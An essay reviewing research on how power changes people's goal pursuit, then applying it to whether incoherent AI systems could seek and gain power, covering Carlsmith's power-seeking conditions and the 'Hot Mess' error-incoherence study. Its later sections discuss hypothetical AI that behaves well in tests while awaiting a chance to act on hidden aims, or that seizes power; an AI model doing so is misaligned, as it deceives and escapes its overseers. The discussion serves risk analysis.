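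Institutions can also hide the consistency of a leader's goals. *A Psychological Perspective on the Puzzle of Revolution* contrasts the utopian dreams of revolutionaries with a poem by W. B. Yeats in which a beggar on horseback and a beggar on foot change places, but the lashing continues. The leaders of a revolution that ends this way may never have meant what they promised, or they may have been sincere but inherited the old police force and could find no other way to govern.

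## Experiments on how holding power changes goal pursuit

Psychologists have tested whether power changes people by giving it to some volunteers and not to others. In these experiments, people with a little power tend to decide faster, start sooner and persist longer at their current task. But they may also switch more completely to a new goal when the situation presents one, so power could make people more focused without making their goals more stable. The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests, because many were small and many only reminded participants of power instead of giving them any.

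### How experimenters give people power

One method is to assign roles. In some of the experiments that Guinote reviews, volunteers act as managers and subordinates. The managers earn a fixed sum, while the subordinates' pay depends on how the managers rate their work, so the managers actually control something the subordinates want. Other experimenters only tell people that they will be the manager in a later group task, and measure how they behave before it starts.

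Experimenters can also give people direct control over rewards. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, put people into groups of seven. One person divided five lottery tickets among five others, while the seventh only watched. Each ticket had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so the five tickets together were worth 50 cents on average. Even with stakes this small, the people who handed out the tickets rated their feeling of power at 5.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.56 for those who watched.

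The most common method is power priming, which means making people feel powerful without giving them anything to control. *From power to action* (2003) introduced the usual technique, in which participants write about a time when they had power over someone else. Other participants write about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary day. Some experiments instead use word fragments that can only be completed as words such as "authority" and "boss". Khademi and colleagues cite a review of 399 experiments in which priming made up 54 per cent of the methods, if role-plays with nothing at stake are counted as priming. In their own tests, people who recalled having power felt about as powerful (5.08) as those who controlled the lottery tickets.

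Many experiments compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, without a neutral group. A difference between the two could arise because powerlessness makes people hesitant, while power leaves them much as they were. Only the comparison with a neutral group is really relevant to what happens to a politician who wins office.

### Deciding, starting, persisting and seizing chances

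*From power to action* reports the first well-known experiments on power and action. People who had power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. People who had recalled having power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan, and to act in a social dilemma whether the action helped or harmed others. The fan experiment comes closest to goal pursuit, because someone who moves the fan to stop the draught is acting on a goal, though a very small one.

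Guinote (2007), in *Power and goal pursuit*, divided goal pursuit into phases and ran one study on each. In the first study, on setting goals, people with power decided on a course of action faster. In the second, on starting to act, they procrastinated less on things they had already decided to do.

The third study examined how people respond when a goal proves difficult. Participants worked on a task that had no solution, and those with power persisted longer and made more attempts. They also tried more ways of reaching the goal, which is the result that best fits the idea of holding an end fixed while changing the means.

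The last study tested whether people act on a goal when a good opportunity comes up. It also examined implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". People with power acted more consistently with their goals when they had the chance, and this effect was independent of the effect of the plans. Their advantage therefore doesn't seem to have come simply from making better plans of this kind.

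These four studies are fairly direct evidence that power helps people pursue a goal once they have one, at least for a short time. They concern two senses of goal consistency, persisting through obstacles and acting on a goal, but they don't show whether people with power keep the same goals for longer. Persistence also isn't always useful, since the powerful participants wasted more time than the others on an insoluble puzzle.

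### Tasks that leaders think are beneath them

People with power work hard at some tasks but not others. DeWall, Baumeister and colleagues (2011), in *How Leaders Self-Regulate Their Task Performance*, first showed that power improved performance even on solitary tasks unrelated to leading. In one experiment, participants expected to be either a manager or a subordinate in a later group task, or didn't yet know which. They then heard different words in each ear and had to respond only to those in one ear. In another, participants recalled having or lacking power and then solved anagrams. Participants with power did better on both tasks.

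DeWall and colleagues then gave leaders work they might consider beneath them, such as arithmetic problems. The leaders withheld effort and did poorly. In the last experiment, the researchers described a single task in different ways and found the same pattern, so the leaders were reacting to what the task seemed to be rather than its difficulty.

Leaders who had first exerted self-control on an unrelated task worked hard even at the unworthy tasks, and sometimes did better than leaders who had not. DeWall and colleagues think that these tired leaders didn't judge whether a task deserved their effort. The extra work made them perform worse later. These are the least secure findings in the paper, because they depend on the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy. Large replications, including one in 2021 led by Kathleen Vohs, a co-author of the paper, have since found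 little or no sign that using self-control depletes it.

Being selective might make a leader more consistent, because refusing minor tasks leaves more time for a main goal. DeWall and colleagues suggest that powerful people may pursue their goals more effectively for this reason. But the leaders in these experiments seem to have sorted tasks by whether they suited a leader rather than whether they served a goal. Suppose Ruth, the councillor who has always wanted to be mayor, wins. She might neglect the planning documents that her tram line depends on because she considers them a clerk's job.

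Power also seems to strengthen some forms of self-control and weaken others. In other experiments, people with power were worse at suppressing thoughts and resisting impulses to act, and they took more risks. Some psychologists therefore distinguish between the self-control needed to start something and keep going and the self-control needed to hold back. If they are right, a dieter who gains power might go to the gym more often but find it harder to resist sweets.

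### Two theories of what power does

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach–inhibition theory in 2003. They started from the idea that people have one motivational system for pursuing rewards (approach) and another for avoiding threats (inhibition). They argued that power activates the approach system because powerful people have plenty of opportunities and few people can punish them. Powerful people therefore notice rewards, feel good, think quickly and automatically, and act with little restraint. Powerless people depend on others who can hurt them, so they watch for threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back.

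Guinote's situated focus theory is mainly about attention. A subordinate has to keep track of the boss's mood, the gossip and the unwritten rules, since any of these might matter. The boss can ignore most of them and concentrate on whatever is relevant to the current goal. Power therefore makes people's thinking more selective and more flexible, because they can switch focus. In her 2017 review, Guinote combined this with part of the approach–inhibition theory. She argues that power makes people want and seek their goals more intensely, that these goals usually come from their role or inclinations, and that seeking pleasure is mostly less important.

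The theories differ on how power affects effort. Schmid (2022) points out in *The effort investment theory of power* that the approach–inhibition theory implies that powerful people should try less hard, because automatic thinking takes little effort. Some evidence supports this. Powerful people seem to be less vigilant, and they rely more on stereotypes when judging others. But they do better than powerless people on tests of cognitive control, where they have to override a habitual response, and they do so by controlling their thinking more. That is hard to explain if power just makes people think automatically. It fits better with the situated focus theory, according to which powerful people save their effort for the task that matters to them.

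Schmid instead proposes that people put in as much effort as they think a goal requires, and stop when the goal seems impossible or not worth the effort. People who are confident in their ability will therefore persist longer at a hard task. If power raises confidence, this would explain why Guinote's participants persisted with an insoluble task. The theory would also explain why DeWall's leaders gave up on arithmetic, which they could do but didn't think important. But Schmid built the theory partly from earlier findings like these, so its fit with them is not an independent test.

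*Getting what you want* (Slabu and Guinote, 2010) reports an experiment on whether a powerful person's focus lasts. Participants thought about either power or powerlessness, then worked towards a goal. They also had to decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. People recognise a word faster when the idea is already on their minds. During the task, the powerful participants were especially quick with words related to their goal, but this advantage shrank as soon as they had achieved it. Powerless participants showed less of an advantage during the task, and it persisted afterwards.

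Dropping a finished goal frees the mind for the next one. But it also means that the sharper focus was on the current task. A politician whose goals are mostly short tasks, such as winning an upcoming vote, could be intensely focused all year without being devoted to anything in particular.

### Does sharper focus mean steadier goals?

Suppose that Mayor Ruth wants both to cut taxes and to build a tram line. Budget meetings remind her of the taxes, and visits to the depot remind her of the trams. As a councillor she had to please colleagues who cared about each goal, so she gave 60 per cent of her effort to whichever was on her mind and 40 per cent to the other. As mayor she can ignore those colleagues, and the split becomes 90 to 10. She is now more single-minded in each meeting but less consistent over the week, because the share of her effort that goes to cutting taxes varies between 10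 and 90 per cent instead of between 40 and 60.

If every meeting were about the budget, the same change would make her steadier. According to the situated focus theory, the effect of power on goal stability therefore depends on whether the same goal keeps coming up. For example, a ruler whose officials discuss only the war will probably stay focused on it.

DeWall and colleagues say that research generally finds powerful people's behaviour to be more variable than other people's. However, some of this evidence is about differences between people. Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002), in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, found that members of more powerful groups differed more from one another. Members of a group can differ widely even if none of them ever changes their mind. This kind of variation may mean that powerful people feel free to be themselves, which is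 nearly the opposite of being swayed by circumstances.

Other experiments suggest that power makes people less influenced by their surroundings. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2008) asked 52 students to invent names for products such as pasta and painkillers. The instructions gave examples and told the students not to copy them, but people usually copy them anyway, for instance by ending every pasta name in "ni". Students who had first completed word fragments related to power avoided the examples' endings in 40 per cent of their names, compared with 18 per cent for the other students. The comparison group was neutral, so powerlessness can't explain the difference.

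In their other experiments, people with power conformed less to other people's opinions. When they negotiated, their own attitude to cooperation influenced them more than their opponent's reputation did. This looks like consistency, because a powerful person would presumably treat a tough opponent much like a friendly one. Michael Kraus, Serena Chen and Dacher Keltner reported in 2011 that power also makes people's descriptions of themselves more consistent. But people can see themselves consistently and still change their goals. For example, a minister who has always considered herself bold and honest could support a policy one year and oppose it the next.

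In their last experiment, Galinsky and colleagues asked people to argue for a position they disagreed with. Those with power felt more strongly that they had chosen to do so, which made the contradiction with their real views uncomfortable, and they changed their views to reduce the discomfort. In this case, their independence from the situation made their opinions less stable. Similarly, a leader who makes a speech to please a coalition partner might end up believing it.

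Galinsky and colleagues think their findings are compatible with Guinote's. In Guinote's experiments, people with power respond more than others to situations that give them a goal or help them achieve one, while in Galinsky's they respond less to examples, opinions and reputations that don't serve their goal. This seems broadly right, but it is sometimes hard to tell beforehand which kind of situation someone is in. For example, a hostile newspaper column could distract a president from a reform or give the president a new goal of punishing the editor.

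Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012) offer a simpler explanation in *Does power magnify the expression of dispositions?* They found that people with power acted more in line with their lasting dispositions than people without power, but this difference disappeared once something brought alternatives to mind. They conclude that power makes people rely more on whatever comes to mind easily, whether because of a lifelong habit or something that happened a minute ago. In a similar model by Hirsh and colleagues, summarised in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, power reduces the conflict between competing responses, so people act on the strongest one, and strong cues in the situation can make an external response the strongest.

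If this explanation is correct, power should make some people more consistent and others less so. Someone who has thought about the same goal every day for twenty years will think of it almost anywhere, and power will help them act on it. But people with several weak goals will pursue whichever one they were most recently reminded of. Power would then exaggerate existing differences in goal stability, and its average effect could be close to zero. To test this, researchers would have to measure how settled people's goals were before giving them power, and then watch them in several situations.

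Power could also make goals steadier by changing which level of the goal hierarchy people think about. Schmid describes a theory by Joe Magee and Pamela Smith that power makes people feel more distant from others and therefore think more abstractly. Abstract thinking draws attention to broad goals, which change more slowly than the concrete goals below them. On this theory, Mayor Ruth would think about what sort of city she wants, and both the budget meeting and the visit to the depot could remind her of that.

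### People with mixed feelings

Power doesn't always lead to action. Durso, Briñol and Petty (2016), in *From Power to Inaction*, reasoned that power makes people trust their own reactions. Feeling powerful should therefore make someone act faster if they are sure that an employee deserves promotion, but hesitate more if they have mixed feelings.

The researchers tested this in two experiments with 318 students in total. Each student read ten facts about an employee called Bob and then wrote about having or lacking power. In one experiment they decided whether to promote Bob, and in the other whether to fire him. Some students read facts that all supported the same decision, while others read five good facts and five bad ones.

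| Facts about Bob | Measure | Felt powerful | Felt powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Wish to delay the decision (0–10) | 6.25 | 5.23 |
| All good or all bad | Wish to delay the decision (0–10) | 3.35 | 3.95 |
| Mixed | Time taken to decide | 6.96 seconds | 6.17 seconds |
| All good or all bad | Time taken to decide | 5.28 seconds | 5.53 seconds |

When the facts were mixed, the powerful students wanted to wait longer (a standardised difference of about 0.5) and took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. When the facts all pointed the same way, the powerful students were slightly quicker, as in earlier research, but chance could explain the difference on either measure.

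The delay was small, at eight tenths of a second, and the students knew that Bob would not really be fired. There was also no neutral group, so powerless people may have stopped caring about the decision when it was difficult. Still, the pattern is interesting because it connects power with conflict between goals. A deputy minister torn between loyalty and ambition might become more hesitant after a promotion, while an equally ambitious colleague with no such loyalty would become bolder. Durso and colleagues mention "old sergeant syndrome", in which a commander cannot decide what to do and fails to act in time to protect the troops.

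### The 2025 meta-analyses

The largest test of the approach–inhibition theory is a meta-analysis by Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, which combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. Sabey and colleagues tested eight of the theory's claims, four about approach and four about inhibition, and concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was linked to approach (noticing rewards and acting freely) more strongly than powerlessness was linked to inhibition (caution).

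Sabey and colleagues also found that power influences behaviour through attention, thought and emotion, and that emotion accounts for most of the effect. People with power tend to feel more pride and happiness, and people who feel these emotions tend to act more boldly. Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business, in *Why power makes people bolder*, that "power is like caffeine", because it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. People with power were more likely both to help others and to be aggressive.

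*From grumpy to cheerful (and back)* (2018) notes, however, that studies have not consistently found that power improves people's mood, and that some theories instead predict that power makes moods more variable. If much of power's effect on goal pursuit comes through mood, and powerful people's moods vary more, their eagerness to pursue a goal could rise and fall even while their power stays the same.

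The theory's main limitation for understanding goal consistency is that none of its eight claims is about keeping the same goals. One claim is that powerful people behave in a less inhibited way, which could mean pursuing an old goal boldly or dropping it for something more exciting. Strong support for the theory is therefore compatible with power making goals more stable, less stable, or neither.

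Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, did a smaller meta-analysis of 261 effect sizes from 245 samples. It distinguishes objective power, which comes with a position such as a rank in a company, from subjective power, which is a person's feeling of being able to influence others. The two correlated at only 0.42, so plenty of people in high positions don't feel especially powerful, and some of their subordinates do.

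| Kind of power | Correlation with approach behaviour | Correlation with inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.09 (39 samples) | 0.09 (5 samples) |
| Subjective | 0.23 (154 samples) | −0.16 (63 samples) |

Wei and Jiao count goal commitment, speaking up and taking risks as approach behaviour, along with cheating and aggression. Feeling powerful had a small to medium correlation with approach behaviour, while actually holding a position of power had a very small one. Results differed greatly between studies. The average correlation for both kinds of power together was 0.20, but Wei and Jiao estimate that the true value in different settings mostly ranges from −0.14 to 0.51, so in some settings people with more power may show less approach behaviour than others.

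The surprising result is that people with more objective power were slightly more inhibited. Wei and Jiao explain it by separating two routes. A high position makes people feel powerful, and people who feel powerful are less inhibited. This indirect route accounts for −0.089. The overall correlation in this part of their analysis was 0.077, so

direct effect = 0.077 − (−0.089) ≈ 0.17.

If two managers feel equally powerful, the one with the higher position tends to be more restrained. Approach behaviour also had a small correlation with position, but the feeling of power accounted for nearly all of it.

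High office might make people more restrained because it brings responsibility, scrutiny and more to lose. If so, experiments that create only the feeling of power leave out an important part of what office does to people. But the estimate of the direct effect comes from only five samples with 2,708 people. Wei and Jiao calculate that 15 unpublished studies with no effect would be enough to make the overall correlation non-significant. By a common rule of thumb, that number should be at least five times the number of samples plus ten, which would be 35 here. The other three correlations pass that test easily. Wei and Jiao also count helping and donating as inhibited behaviour, along with silence and withdrawal, so senior people might be more helpful rather than more hesitant. Most of the evidence on objective power compares people who already hold different positions, which can't show that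 the position changed them.

### Failed replications and guessed hypotheses

According to Durso and colleagues, experiments on power have typically had 20 to 40 people in each group. With 30 in each, the standardised difference must be at least about 0.52 to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2, only about one experiment in eight will reach that threshold, and those that do will exaggerate the effect more than twofold. Since journals are more likely to publish significant results, a collection of small published experiments can make a weak effect look strong.

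Power may improve motor skill much less than first reported. In 2012, Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that people who recalled having power were much better at golf putting and darts, with standardised differences of 0.71 and 0.73. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment twice and added two online tracing tasks and a word search. In the first golf experiment, 73 students each took eight putts. Those who had recalled having power made 4.25 on average, and the others made 4.05. Across the tests of motor skill, with 603 participants, the standardised difference was 0.09, and the true difference could plausibly be zero.

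Adding the original experiments, which had only 82 participants, raised the estimate to 0.19, so Cusack and colleagues accept that there might be a modest benefit. But the improvements weren't related to how powerful people felt or how much power their stories described. In the first experiment, outside readers saw far more power in the power group's stories than in the control group's, yet the power group did not report feeling clearly more in charge during the events they described. If the method sometimes fails to make people feel powerful, a failed replication is weaker evidence against the effects of power, and a successful one is harder to interpret.

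Golf is very different from goal pursuit, so these failures don't refute Guinote's findings on persistence. But they are a reason for caution about other large effects from small experiments that used the same priming method.

Demand effects are a different problem, because participants may guess what an experimenter expects and behave accordingly. Most people have firm ideas about how the powerful behave. In a survey that Guinote cites, three quarters of British members of parliament chose decisiveness as a key quality in a prime minister, while 32 per cent chose honesty. Someone who has just written a page about being the boss, and then has to make a decision, might act decisively because the experimenter seems to expect it.

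Khademi and colleagues tested how often participants guess what a power experiment is about. In a preliminary study with 606 people, 44 per cent of those who wrote about power could tell that the study was about power or control, compared with 15 per cent of those in the lottery experiment. The main study had about 1,630 participants and measured risk-taking with a questionnaire and two tasks involving real money: a lottery, and a game of inflating a virtual balloon that pays more the bigger it gets but nothing if it bursts. More people guessed the hypothesis after priming than after receiving real control over the tickets. More people also guessed it if the researchers had asked how powerful they felt, a routine check in this field.

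In Khademi and colleagues' study, power increased risk-taking slightly on the questionnaire but had no significant effect on either task with real money. The sample was large enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.14, so any effect on the paid tasks was probably very small. This is a serious problem for claims about power and risk, but its implications for goal pursuit are less clear because the study didn't measure persistence or focus.

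*Priming Behavior* (2023) is a meta-analysis of 351 studies in which people encountered a word or image in passing and researchers then observed what they did. The average effect was moderate (d = 0.37) and remained stable after several adjustments for publication bias, which is good evidence that priming in general can influence behaviour. However, the studies covered many subjects besides power, and writing an essay about being in charge is much less subtle than glimpsing a word. The result therefore supports methods like Galinsky's word fragments better than it supports the essays that most power researchers use. The adjustments for publication bias also don't correct for participants who guess the hypothesis.

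Another reply is that different methods give similar results. Guinote says that assigned roles, control over rewards and recalled episodes generally have similar effects, and DeWall and colleagues found that expecting a powerful role and recalling an experience of power both improved performance. If essays worked only by revealing the hypothesis, people with real control might be expected to give different results. But people in role-plays also learn how they are supposed to behave, so it is less reassuring when essays and role-plays agree than when either agrees with a method like the lottery.

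Annika Scholl and Kai Sassenberg also tried to rule out demand effects directly in experiments discussed in Discover's *Power makes people deliberate less over emails*. They were confident that their powerful participants weren't deliberating less just because they thought they should. The article objects that participants knew the emails were part of the study and not real, and suggests measuring how long people spend on real emails during a break.

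The best defence against the charge of demand effects may be that some findings are hard to guess. Few participants in Durso's experiments would have expected power to make them slower when the facts about Bob were mixed but not when they were one-sided. It is also hard to guess that leaders would do badly at arithmetic because it seems beneath them. Demand effects are more likely to explain the simplest findings, such as powerful people being quick and bold, than these complicated ones. But complicated findings from small samples are also the most likely to be flukes.

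### From one session to years in office

Even if every experiment replicated, applying the results to rulers would be a large step. In most of the experiments, the goal lasted only for the session and often came from the experimenter. Participants had little opportunity to abandon it for another, and none to find out whether they still wanted it a year later. The feeling of power was also new to them, whereas a president in a ninth year of office has had a long time to get used to being obeyed. It is unknown whether the effects fade, stay the same or grow over such periods. Studies of promoted employees cover several years, but they measured conscientiousness rather than goals, and their results conflict on whether it rose or fell.

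Experiments also differ from real life because they assign power at random, while real office goes mostly to people who wanted it. If power strengthens whatever goal comes most easily to mind, it may affect someone who has schemed for thirty years quite differently from a student made manager by a coin toss. It could also strengthen a taste for risk or revenge, which may be one reason some tyrants seem to have become more erratic once they were secure.

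Researchers could study something closer to real power by asking candidates in close elections what they most want to achieve, both before the vote and every year afterwards. Luck largely decides the closest races, so the losers would be a fair comparison group for the winners. If power makes goals steadier, the winners' answers should change less from year to year than the losers'. However, the winners would have to defend their promises in public, which might keep their answers the same after their real aims had changed.

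Holding office also brings people into contact with others who have power. Guinote notes that when powerful people work together on panels and committees, they often come into conflict and perform worse, both individually and as a group. The manager in an experiment deals only with subordinates, whereas a prime minister spends much of the week with ministers, party leaders and foreign heads of government who have strong agendas.

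## What human power-seekers suggest about AI coherence

People who changed their plans, contradicted themselves and gave in to temptation have still taken over countries, so an AI system could probably gain dangerous power without being perfectly coherent. This makes it less reassuring that AI models often fail in inconsistent ways. But evidence about people can't show how little coherence would be enough, since almost every adult can follow a plan for years.

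### The argument from powerful people

The argument has four steps:

1. Some people have gained far more power than almost everyone else.
2. At least some of them were not much more coherent than ordinary people.
3. So a person can gain that much power without being unusually coherent.
4. If a person can, then an AI system with similar or greater abilities probably can too.

Coherence could still be useful even if step 3 is right, just as a rich family is useful to a politician without being necessary. Step 3 could also be right even if some rulers were exceptionally coherent, as long as others weren't.

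Step 2 is plausible but not well established. If goal consistency is only weakly related to power, a substantial minority of the most powerful people should be less consistent than average. But hardly anyone has measured how long such people keep the same goals, and Hitler seems to have kept two of his for about twenty years. Step 4 is the most doubtful, because AI systems differ from people in ways that affect how much coherence they would need.

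Writers on AI have drawn two lessons from human incoherence, and both could be right. Some conclude that an incoherent AI system could still be dangerous, because incoherent people have been. Others, including Sohl-Dickstein, conclude that a very capable AI system is unlikely to pursue one wrong goal single-mindedly, because people are very capable and don't. The first lesson is about how much coherence a takeover requires, and the second is about how much coherence AI systems will have. An AI system might be as incoherent as a typical general and still stage a coup, so the prospect of incoherent AI is reassuring only if seizing power takes more coherence than people have.

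### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to test whether more intelligent things behave more coherently. The participants were 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entries in total. Five participants, one of whom had also drawn up a list, then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis.

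The coherence rankings of living creatures, organisations and AI models were based on how well one fixed goal could explain their behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far they were from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". In all three groups, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. AI models were also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

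The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, probably because they understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that clever things may look incoherent only because their plans are harder to follow. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand less of what it is doing. The survey's wording also seems to mix simplicity with coherence. A parent with a job and a choir has more goals than a thermostat, but those goals may not undermine one another.

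The ranking of well-known people has a further problem. People can become famous by being brilliant or single-minded, and those who are neither seldom do. The two qualities could therefore be inversely related among the famous even if they are unrelated in the general population.

Even if more intelligent agents are less coherent, they may still be better at achieving their goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. Suppose a small charity has 10 units of ability and applies 90 per cent of them to its mission, while a large corporation has 100 units and applies 40 per cent. The corporation wastes 60 units, but its effective ability is still 40, compared with the charity's 9.

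### Inconsistent errors in AI models

Hägele and colleagues replaced these opinions with measurements of how AI models fail. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The revised paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence."

For example, suppose that three models each attempt a programming task many times, and that ten automatic tests check every attempt. If a model passes a particular test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). For a model that passes every test nine times in ten, this gives

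0.10 = 0.01 + 0.09,

so its error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90 per cent.

| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test and passes the other nine | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test one time in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Fails each test nine times in ten | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

The top two models fail equally often, but one has a fixed fault and the other slips at random. Hägele and colleagues compare a fixed fault to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and random slips to industrial accidents.

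The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025 but are well behind the best ones now. The questions and tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, and the models attempted each one at least 30 times. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

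The clearest result was that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question also had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to move towards it reliably, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

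Averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance without changing bias. In principle, averaging nine independent attempts cuts variance to a ninth, which would lower variance's share of error for the second model in the table from 90 to 50 per cent. Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Hägele and colleagues summarize the work with an example in which an AI system running a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and there is a meltdown. They think future failures may look more like this than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to pursue. They still worry about systems that coherently pursue a goal their developers trained for but chose badly.

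### What critics say about the measure

A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what most people mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have error-incoherence of nearly 100 per cent while making almost no errors. A rock would be perfectly coherent by this measure, since it always does the same thing. In the table, likewise, the model that fails one time in ten has nine times the error-incoherence of the model that fails nine times in ten.

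A high share of variance in a model's errors therefore shows little about its goals or how much harm it could do. An AI system might behave well during testing while waiting for a chance to act on a different aim. Its few errors in the tests could all be random, so it would look friendly but slightly unreliable. A commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes to be unpredictable. A good poker player, for example, varies when to bluff because they consistently want to win.

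In reply, a co-author of the paper agreed with some of these criticisms and said the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The study measured whether a model makes the same errors from one attempt to the next, not how few errors it makes or whether its errors are consistent within a single attempt.

When people call a politician single-minded, they usually mean something closer to consistency within a single attempt. Suppose someone could rerun the life of Ruth, the councillor who has wanted to be mayor since she was nineteen, thirty times from the age of eighteen. She might want to be mayor in some lives and a vet or a sailing instructor in others, which would make her very inconsistent between lives, but she could still be single-minded within each one. An AI system might likewise choose a different goal every time someone started it and then pursue that goal steadily.

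Another commenter doubts that such a system would be stable, because a goal held in place by so little may change again. This worry seems reasonable for a system with a poor memory, but less so for one that writes down its plan and rereads it.

The same commenter gives the best defence of the study. If AI systems become generally capable before they learn the right goal, they should fail consistently, because a capable system with a wrong goal would usually identify the action that served its goal and take it every time. So inconsistent failures are some evidence that this isn't happening. Still, the commenter thinks the study is extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. That seems about right, since most of the tasks were exam questions and programming problems, which gave a model with hidden aims little reason to reveal them.

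### How much coherence a plan for power needs

In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI system would have to meet before it sought power in the way people fear. It would have to make plans, act on them, and recognise that gaining power was an option. It would also have to care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. For example, a system that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to steal computers to help with it. And the system would have to prefer seeking power to its best alternative, given the risk of failure and any reluctance it had to lie or steal.

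Carlsmith's list also includes "adequate execution coherence", which means sticking to a plan well enough to carry it out. He notes that people often lack this too, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't.

What counts as adequate depends on the length of the plan. Suppose that at each step, an agent has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the plan for good. Its chance of finishing a plan with 100 steps is

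0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

but its chance of finishing one with 1,000 steps is only about 1 in 23,000. If the agent instead loses a day whenever it gets distracted and then returns to the plan, the same distractions add only about ten days to the longer plan. Ruth is incoherent in this milder way, since she skips fundraising calls to go sailing but always runs for mayor again. For a long plan, keeping the goal may matter much more than avoiding lapses.

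Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that can carry out long plans, because customers want AI that can finish a week-long software project or run a company. He is less sure that they will want systems that care about the distant future. Many useful tasks are short, although some, such as helping a firm grow over five years, take longer.

Incoherence also has disadvantages, which may push AI systems to become more coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If this person has an apple and will pay 10p for each improvement, they will swap it for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. They end up with the fruit they started with and 30p less.

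A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort introducing policies and then scrapping them, even if none of them means to undo the others' work. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways such losses could make AI more coherent. A system might notice the waste and change itself, its developers might change it, or more coherent systems might outcompete it. Grace also thinks more coherent systems will usually pursue their goals more forcefully.

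Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace points out that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, a system will fix its preferences only if it can detect a conflict among them, has enough to lose, wants to avoid the loss and can change what it prefers. People mostly can't choose their preferences, but an AI system might be able to do so more easily, particularly if it could retrain itself.

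In 2026 the forum writer 1a3orn gave a reason to doubt that AI will become more coherent simply by becoming more capable. People make themselves more capable by earning money, befriending powerful people and studying. They become more coherent by doing quite different things, such as going on a long walk to think about what they have really wanted over the years. Research on who gains power fits this fairly well, since extraversion and dominance seem to help people become leaders at least as much as conscientiousness does.

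A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that AI will become more coherent, because a system can only solve new problems through long chains of reasoning if it stays on task, and AI companies are trying hard to build systems that do. This is a good reason to expect more coherence within each task, but a weaker reason to expect one lasting goal across tasks, since a good barrister can argue single-mindedly for a landlord one day and a tenant the next.

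Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that no physical system can be perfectly coherent, because finding the best action in every situation would take too much computation. Grace therefore calls all real goal-seekers "pseudo-agents". They range from thermostats to systems that would build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature. Humans may not be very far along that range, but they are already alarming. Customers might prefer AI well short of the far end, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

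Two replies suggest that this might not last. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that the first general AI systems may be pseudo-agents, but doubts that later superintelligent ones will be. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that powerful AI may never have one fixed goal because no human or animal has one, but a commenter replies that incoherent agents can still build coherent ones, as people may now be doing. If so, an AI system too distractible to take over anything itself could still be dangerous because it might design a coherent one.

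### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The studies of human consistency compare people with other people, all of whom can plan over years. Even the cadets who dropped out of West Point had finished school and a demanding application, and the least consistent participants in the Dutch study of choices could presumably keep up ordinary commitments such as paying rent. Similarly, finding that reading speed has almost nothing to do with becoming a mayor wouldn't show that people who can't read have the same chance as everyone else. The data on people suggest that ordinary human coherence can be enough to gain great power, but they don't show whether a system that loses track of its goal within hours could do the same.

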